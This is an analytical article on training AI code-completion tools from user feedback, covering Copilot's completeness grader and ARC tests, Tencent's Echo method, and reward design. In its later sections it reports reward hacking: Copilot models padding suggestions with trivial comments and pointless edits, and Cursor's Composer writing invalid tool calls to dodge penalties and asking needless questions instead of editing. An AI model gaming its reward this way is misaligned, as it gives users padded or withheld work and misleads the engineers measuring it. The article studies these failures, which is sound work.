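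For example, suppose the model writes eight responses to a prompt and the main judge passes six, two of which stop after a function's signature. The six passing responses score 1 and the other two score 0, so the average is 0.75. In the policy gradient formula, all six have a weight of $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, so training makes them more likely, including the two fragments. With the completeness check, the fragments score 0 and the average falls to 0.5. Their weight becomes −0.5, so training makes them less likely, while the weight of the four complete responses doubles to 0.5.

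The reward doesn't increase with a suggestion's length, unlike the bonus for additional edits that the engineers had tried and abandoned. A suggestion can even be shorter than the reference if it completes the whole task.

But the check can't catch a fragment when the reference is also a fragment, which is presumably why the engineers introduced the check together with the rewritten examples. The check also works only if the model sometimes finishes its suggestions. If all eight responses were fragments, each would score 0, the same as the average, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

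After these changes, the average number of characters inserted per edit rose 54% in an offline test, from 38.04 to 58.56. This figure covers both changes, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the examples and how much from the check. The final model was also better at filling in missing code. When several lines were removed from a working program, 82.3% of its replacements passed the program's tests, compared with 75.9% for the combined model it was built from.

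### What users accepted and what they kept

Longer suggestions did not reliably restore ARC. The engineers trained ten candidate models with the longer examples and the completeness check, then tested them on users. The first model's 30-second ARC was 7.94% lower than that of the existing models, a difference that could have been due to chance. Five of the first nine had a statistically significant drop in 5-minute ARC.

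The engineers tested the tenth candidate twice, first changing only the model and then also making four changes to the client. The table compares each version with the combined model and the completion model working together.

| Change per user | New model only | New model and client |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.73%* | +4.78% |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.92% | +4.43% |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.24%* | −10.06%* |
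| ARC after 30 seconds | −13.27%* | −3.25% |
| ARC after 5 minutes | −11.56%* | −2.42% |

An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant before any correction for testing many measures at once.

Counting accepted suggestions would have missed the problem in the model-only test, because acceptances rose by about 3% while ARC fell by about 13%. Leaving aside ARC's cap, the number of characters users kept per accepted suggestion must have fallen by about 16% (0.8673 ÷ 1.0292 ≈ 0.84). That figure combines changes in the length of accepted suggestions and in the share of their characters that users kept.

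The two time windows give some evidence about which of them fell. If users were accepting promising starts and rewriting them later, the loss should have grown between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, but it shrank slightly. Users may still have rewritten more text in the first 30 seconds, or the accepted suggestions may have been shorter than those from the old pair of models.

Shorter accepted text isn't always a loss to the user. With the adapted client, users saw 12.16% fewer ghost text suggestions and more edits of other kinds. Changing `Fa` to `Fish` adds only a few characters, and deleting a faulty line presumably adds none, so such edits add little to ARC even when they are what the programmer needs. Some of the fall in ARC may reflect a shift from writing new code to correcting existing code.

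It is also unclear how much the client changes helped. The ARC loss was ten percentage points smaller with them, but in separate experiments none of the four changes had a significant effect on 30-second ARC, and their estimated effects add up to only about six points. The model-only test and the model-and-client test also involved different users at different times, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

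Microsoft released the version with the adapted client. It lowered ARC by an estimated 3.25%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 2% rise, so ARC may still be somewhat lower than before. A September 2026 VS Code post mentioned significant "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". The later technical report is more cautious, noting that the fall in dismissals is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's 12 measures.

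Offline tests would not have predicted the ARC results well. In one test, a language model predicts whether new suggestions would be accepted or rejected in the recorded situations described earlier. Among the ten candidates, those with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have lower ARC, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at 30 seconds and −0.24 at 5 minutes. Accuracy at filling in several missing lines had a weak positive correlation with ARC, of 0.30 at 30 seconds and 0.36 at 5 minutes. With so few candidates, all of these correlations could be due to chance.

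The reward came from the grader, and users' responses only helped to calibrate its main judge, so this was not a case of a model collapsing because it was trained on acceptances. The calibration cut the judge's false negatives by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. It could still have passed on some bias, since a judge calibrated on users who accept promising starts may learn to approve of them, but the completeness check worked against that. GitHub has said that training with a grader stops its next edit model from "collapsing into simple scenarios", though it published no measurements of this.

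### How much should one suggestion cover?

Some developers don't want long suggestions, even complete ones, so the eagerness setting that Steenhoek and Abdullaev introduced controls the size of edits as well as how often they appear. To train it, engineers collected several responses to each prompt, kept the good ones and sorted them by how many characters they changed. The smaller edits became examples for the low setting and the larger ones for the high setting.

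In their demonstration, a programmer starts a Python class for managing models. On the low setting, Copilot makes five small suggestions and leaves the programmer to decide which methods to add. On the high setting, it makes three larger ones, which also handle the error of removing a model that doesn't exist. Both settings are meant to produce complete suggestions, so a programmer can ask for small steps without getting fragments. The vendor also doesn't have to infer from acceptances how much code the programmer wants at a time.

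### Training on the code users leave behind

Microsoft used a language model to write its longer examples, while the Chinese technology company Tencent took its examples from what its users eventually wrote. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the completion model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day.

When the editor requests a suggestion, their method records the code before and after the cursor as two anchors. As long as both anchors stay in place and the cursor is between them, the programmer is still filling the gap. When the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, the method takes whatever is in the gap as the final text.

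For example, suppose a programmer pauses after typing `total = ` and the tool suggests `sum(prices)`. The programmer ignores the suggestion, types `sum(p.amount for p in payments if p.paid)`, adds a line to return the total, and then opens another file. Echo records the code the programmer wrote instead, while an acceptance log would record only the rejection.

Since the gap usually contains more than one suggestion's worth of code, a second language model then shortens it. This model is told to keep the next logical unit, such as a line or a function call, and to make it short enough for a user to check in seconds. Here it would probably keep the call to `sum` and drop the line after it.

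With $F_i$ for the shortened final text, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ for the code before and after the cursor, training maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(F_i \mid P_i, Q_i).$$

This formula leaves out the factor $A_i$ that appears in the earlier formula for training on acceptances, so the model also learns from places where it made a wrong suggestion or none.

This should help with the problem that Microsoft's engineers suspected, because when a user accepts a promising start and finishes it by hand, the gap contains the finished version. Whether the model learns to write all of it depends on where the second language model makes the cut. The vendor now controls the length through its instructions to that second model, and different instructions could produce a model that writes much more or much less from the same logs.

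The final text isn't always finished code. Programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it later, but the method sets no minimum for how long the code must stay in place, so a programmer who accepts a suggestion and immediately opens another file appears to have approved it. A programmer who goes back to fix an earlier line may also change an anchor and end the recording halfway through. Dong and colleagues filter out examples with syntax errors or inconsistent variables, which should catch some of these cases but not code that runs and does the wrong thing.

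*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), which draws on 53,600 edits, uses a related task in which a model takes an inserted completion and predicts what it will look like after the user's last edits.

### Rationing short and empty examples

Dong and colleagues changed the proportions of short, medium and long final texts before training on them. They reduced the number of very short examples, such as closing braces, because the model could already predict these. They increased the number of medium-length blocks, which contain more of what the model has yet to learn, such as how to use a complicated library. They also cut very long examples, which are rare and more likely to teach the model to make things up.

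They don't give the proportions, but if, for example, closing braces make up 40% of the examples and the vendor keeps one in four of those and everything else, their share drops to 14% (10 out of 70).

Developers also have to be careful with empty examples, in which the programmer writes nothing in the gap and the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best results came from one empty example for every ten with code. With more empty examples, the model made too few suggestions. Dong and colleagues explain that silence is a simple pattern, so a model can learn it as a "lazy" answer. They found that larger datasets needed an even smaller share of empty examples.

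An empty response can also be the most likely one because there is only one way to write nothing, while the probability of writing code is split among many continuations. In the chatbot example, "I don't know" was more likely than any one of a hundred names for the same reason. Suppose programmers write one of five equally common continuations in some situation. If a third of the training examples are empty, a well-trained model gives the empty response a probability of 33% and each continuation 13%. A tool that picks the most likely response will then show nothing, although programmers want code two thirds of the time. With Tencent's ratio, the empty response has a probability of 9% and each continuation 18%, so the tool makes a suggestion.

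The right share of examples with no edit depends on the product and the training method. Copilot's engineers used far more of these examples, which still made up 21% of the reinforcement learning data for their combined editing model, down from the 45% mentioned earlier.

One of Tencent's filters could make suggestions more generic. It removes some examples to which a language model assigns a low probability, because these are often large blocks of pasted code. But unusual code that a programmer typed on purpose also gets a low probability. Dong and colleagues argue that data from real users is valuable mainly for its rare, company-specific knowledge, and this filter may remove some of that knowledge.

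### Why acceptance rose more than the share of code

Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code that came from the tool rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. The table also shows results for users outside the company and for two of the languages they used.

| Users | Acceptance rate | AI-written share of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 25.7% → 35.7% | 35.2% → 38.3% |
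| External, all languages | 25.0% → 37.6% | 36.1% → 40.6% |
| External, Java | 28.6% → 38.3% | 31.8% → 39.0% |
| External, C and C++ | 25.3% → 39.4% | 47.7% → 49.0% |

At Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose by 39% and the AI-written share of code by only 9%, both in relative terms. Assuming the total amount of code stayed the same, the share would have reached about 49% if the tool had made as many suggestions as before and the accepted ones had been just as long. It reached 38.3%, so the number of suggestions multiplied by the average length of the accepted ones must have fallen by about 22%.

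The new model may therefore have made fewer suggestions, or users may have accepted shorter ones. Either is plausible because the training included empty examples and a step that shortened the final text. But Dong and colleagues don't report how many suggestions each model showed, and their table of external results has no column for the average length of a suggestion, though its caption defines that measure. The amount of code that programmers wrote may also have changed over the five months.

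The gains also differ a lot by language. For C and C++, the acceptance rate rose by 56% and the AI-written share by 3%, while for Java they rose by 34% and 22%. A given rise in acceptance rate evidently doesn't add a fixed amount of code.

A vendor can raise the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions, although Dong and colleagues call these production measures "un-gamifiable". The rise in the AI-written share is better evidence that the tool became more useful, though wordier code would also raise that share. Dong and colleagues don't report assigning users to the two models at random. The Tencent Cloud figures track one group over time while the team kept changing its methods, so something other than the training data may have contributed.

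### The model's influence on the final code

The model can influence the final text, because the gap may contain suggestions that the user accepted. Even code that the user typed may follow an idea from a suggestion. This influence could be substantial, since more than a third of the code at Tencent Cloud came from the tool.

Suppose that when users accept a suggestion they leave it as it is, and when they reject one they write what they would have written anyway. Let $h(x)$ be the share of users who would write $x$ unaided. If the next model imitates the final code, the share of $x$ among its suggestions is

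$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,a(x) + (1 - A_t)\,h(x).$$

The first term is code that users accepted, and the second is code they wrote after a rejection. At the fixed point,

$$p(x) \propto \frac{h(x)}{1 - a(x)},$$

so whatever users accept most readily is still overrepresented.

For example, suppose half of programmers would handle an error in Python with the catch-all `except Exception`, and half would name the specific error. Users accept the catch-all 60% of the time and the specific version 30% of the time. After one round of retraining, the catch-all makes up 57.5% of suggestions, and it eventually settles at 64%. The drift is limited because the training data also includes the code that users write after a rejection, which acts much like the human-written data in the earlier mixing rule. If the vendor trained only on accepted suggestions, the model would eventually suggest only the catch-all.

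The real drift could be larger if users are still influenced by suggestions they reject, or smaller if they often correct code they have accepted. Tencent's results don't settle this, because the main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and did not measure what happens over many rounds of retraining on each new model's own logs.

Dong and colleagues also ran an offline test in which Python suggestions became more similar to reference code as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. If the reference code came from people who were using the tool, earlier models' suggestions may explain part of that similarity.

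They acknowledge that the final code may also be a developer's temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack, and propose an automated system to assess its quality. Such a system could remove bad code, but it would not measure how much of the good code came from the model. A vendor could measure that by withholding suggestions at a small random share of pauses and comparing what users write there. CodeBuddy receives about 2.7 million requests a day from Tencent Cloud, so withholding 1% of suggestions would yield more than 50,000 samples in two days.

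## How rewards for length and survival fail

A vendor that corrects for short suggestions can end up with suggestions that are too long. GitHub reports that an early reinforcement-learning version of the Copilot completion model it released in 2025 over-optimized for longer completions and added too many comments, which the company calls reward hacking. GitHub then added "comment guardrails" meant to keep completions concise, and penalized unnecessary commentary.

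GitHub gives no figures and doesn't say which part of the reward favored length. But comments are an easy way to add length because, unlike a wrong function call, they can't break the program. If the model writes the comment "calculate the total" above `total = sum(prices)`, the code still compiles and passes its tests, and the user has little reason to delete the comment.

Suppose a vendor rewards the expected number of characters that users keep, and the model adds a 40-character comment to a 60-character line.

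| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Length in characters | Share of accepted text kept | Characters kept per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40% | 60 | 90% | 21.6 |
| Same code with a comment | 36% | 100 | 90% | 32.4 |

Adding the comment raises the reward by half, although the code is the same and fewer users accept the suggestion. The acceptance rate would have to fall to 24% before padding stopped increasing the reward. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that longer suggestions can also raise ARC, GitHub's count of accepted and retained characters, even if users keep the same fraction of what they accept.

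### A bonus for making more edits

Copilot's 2026 model padded its responses when its engineers tried to get it to suggest several edits at once. Extra edits are useful because the client can store them and show the next one as soon as the user accepts the first. One version of the reward added 0.1 to the grader's score for a response with two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. A response got the bonus only if the grader had scored its quality at 0.7 or higher.

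That minimum doesn't prevent padding. A single edit with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.8 after the deduction. If the model adds a pointless second edit and the quality score drops to 0.8, the bonus brings the reward to 0.9.

The engineers compared nine models trained with some version of the bonus and nine trained without it. The table gives the median for each group in offline tests, where a language model judged whether users would accept the edits.

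| Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per response | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Judged acceptance rate | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| Judged rejection rate | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Responses with badly formed edits | 0.56% | 0.73% |

The bonus models made slightly more edits, but the judge predicted that users would accept fewer of them. The engineers found that models had learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The judged rejection rate also fell, perhaps because these models more often made no edit at all. The adjustment could have encouraged this, because it penalized single edits but not making none.

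The engineers make no statistical claims about these differences. The groups were small and unmatched, so something other than the bonus may explain the results. They still dropped the bonus and left such tradeoffs to the language model that grades the responses.

Penalties can also go too far. In another unmatched comparison, of twelve models, the engineers penalized some models for edits that were correct but inefficiently expressed. Those models tended to be worse at filling in missing code than models penalized only for serious errors. A penalty on comments could similarly discourage useful ones.

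### When the reward spreads to later lines

A model can also write too much even when nothing in its reward favors length. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in one line of code using other files in the same project. The model wrote six responses to each prompt, and the main reward depended on how closely each response matched the real line.

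This kind of training gives every token in a response the same credit. If a correct first line earns a high reward, training also makes any unnecessary lines after it more likely. Dai and colleagues call this "reward leakage" and report "substantial over-completion" in their experiments.

The leakage doesn't necessarily favor long responses. If only the first line affects the reward, stopping after that line and continuing receive the same reward, so the updates should roughly cancel out over many samples. But with six responses per prompt, chance strongly influences which behavior training reinforces. A model that already writes extra lines most of the time is more likely to drift toward always doing so than toward always stopping. Without constraints, the models often wrote several lines or even large parts of a file.

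The researchers added a reward of 1 for responses of exactly one line and 0 for all others. They gave it a weight of only 0.1, but that is enough to decide between two otherwise equally good responses.

The rule works because the right answer in their task is always one line. In a product that should sometimes suggest whole blocks, the same rule would bring back the bias toward short suggestions. Copilot's completeness grader is more flexible, but it checks only for missing code, so other parts of the reward have to discourage unnecessary code.

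### Why text survives

Rewarding survival looks safer than rewarding length, since users can delete padding they don't want. But text also survives when nobody checks it.

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, compared what happened to accepted suggestions in prose and in code. The prose came from 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. By the final text, writers had deleted 7.2% of the characters that the AI inserted and 9.6% of their own.

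Davalos and Zhang analyzed accepted completions from the RealHumanEval experiment described earlier. Only 13.7% survived intact to the end of the task, and programmers discarded 62.2%.

One possible explanation is that programmers run their code and errors force them to look at it again, while prose has no such test. But the two datasets also differ in their participants, tasks, suggestion lengths and ways of measuring survival. The writers may also have chosen well, since they typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, about 19 times their usual gap between keystrokes. A survival rate can't show whether a writer checked a sentence and liked it or never read it.

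Comments are like prose in this respect because running the program doesn't test them, so a reward for survival would probably do little to discourage the padding GitHub found.

Survival also depends on which file the code is in. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects. (A coding agent carries out whole programming tasks instead of suggesting text at the cursor.) The researchers tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change again. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, a model using only each file's size and recent history picked the one that changed 78% of the time. A model using the words in the code did so 70% of the time.

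A reward for long survival would therefore partly reward a tool for making suggestions in parts of a project that programmers rarely edit. It would probably also favor boilerplate, the standard code that many programs need. Programmers rarely have to change a routine constructor, even if the tool saved them almost no thought by writing it.

### Following code for months

ARC checks accepted text after 30 seconds or 5 minutes, while Rahman and colleagues followed every line for at least five months after a project merged it into its main code. The table counts each pull request equally, however many lines it added.

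| Who wrote the lines | Changed or deleted within 14 days | Changed or deleted by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |
| Supervised agents, mainly Copilot and Codex | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin, a more autonomous agent | 12.0% | 38.0% |

Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. These lines were already part of the project, so they aren't directly comparable with ghost text that a user has just accepted. A five-minute check catches most of the early deletions and rewrites described above, but misses changes that come weeks later.

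Waiting longer creates a different problem, because people change code for many reasons. Only 35.6% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code. Many of the others added features or tidied the code. A vendor that waited several months to judge a suggestion could penalize a good one because the program later gained a new feature.

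Code of different quality can also survive at similar rates. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written and human-written code changed at about the same overall rate, but agent-written code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes.

Across projects, the extra maintenance was about 6% greater for each additional 10 percentage points of merges made without review. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that unread code survives until it causes trouble.

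Some faulty code lasts for months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted more than 100,000 problems that AI-written commits had introduced and that were still present in February 2026. Some were more than nine months old.

Survival figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which never change. The reformatting therefore affects 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. In ARC, one large block can similarly outweigh dozens of small suggestions.

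A later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analyzed the same projects in 88 ways. In almost all of them, code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code, though the size of the difference varied.

Whether Devin's code changed sooner than human code depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that it changed significantly sooner when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random. The researchers also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, and the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits.

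### How Cursor's agent avoided penalties

Long windows are also too slow for a vendor that retrains its model every few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives more detail on the live training of Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. At that pace, it could release about 190 versions in 40 days, the median time to a change in the open-source data.

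In a randomized experiment, live training increased the persistence of Composer's edits in users' code by 2.28%. Users also sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post omits how long an edit had to last, the margins of error, and how many edits each version made. The number of edits matters because an agent can improve its persistence rate by attempting only safe ones.

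Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. At first, the engineers discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one. It learned to avoid penalties by writing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The earlier policy gradient formula shows how this can happen. It weights each response by $R - b$, its reward minus a baseline. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the baseline is 0.5. On a hard task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, the average weight of a real attempt is

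$$0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3,$$

so training makes attempts less likely. A discarded example has no effect on training, as if its weight were 0, so broken calls become more common by comparison. The engineers fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call then has a weight of −0.5, which makes it a worse choice than trying.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it avoided the penalty for bad code by writing none. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They say editing rates would otherwise have fallen steeply.

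An autocomplete model that stops making suggestions avoids penalties in much the same way. But Cursor's simplified reward for autocomplete favors showing a suggestion once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, while Composer's reward apparently had no such threshold.

Users can also notice needless questions more easily than missing suggestions, because they have to answer each question. Their answers give the agent information for its next attempt. Someone using ghost text can't see which suggestions the tool withheld, and the tool gets no response to learn from.

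Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking succeeds less easily in live training than in simulations, because real users are less forgiving. That depends on whether the reward captures what annoys them. The reward favored the clarifying questions, for example, so the engineers had to find the problem by monitoring.

### What several measures can catch

Tracking several measures helps a vendor notice when a model improves one at the expense of another. If an agent's edits persist more often while the number of edits falls, the agent may just be avoiding difficult work. If ARC rises while users accept fewer suggestions, the vendor can check whether the extra text is padding.

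Several measures are less useful when users don't react to a fault. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes two candidate models that met all the quantitative criteria in one round of experiments. Further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put new code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The engineers collected 19 cases based on such failures and used them to screen later models. The model they released passes 18 and still duplicates code in the other.

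Acceptances, dismissals and retained characters all depend on what users notice. To detect wrong lines that users accept without reading, the vendor needs evidence that doesn't depend on users' immediate reactions, such as tests or later bug fixes.

Using more measures also makes false alarms more likely. If an experiment tracks 12 independent measures and tests each at the usual 5% level, a new model that changes nothing will still appear to change at least one of them 46% of the time. Copilot's measures are related to one another, so the real figure is probably lower. Testing many candidate models also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the engineers tried 24 without adjusting for this.

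Small losses, such as the possible fall in ARC with Copilot's released model, can go undetected. If ten successive releases each lowered ARC by 3% without reaching statistical significance, the total loss would be 26%. Microsoft's engineers compared each stage of the new model with the system it was replacing, but did not directly compare the final version with the original three-model system. A vendor could detect a gradual decline by keeping an old model in use for a small, randomly chosen group of users.
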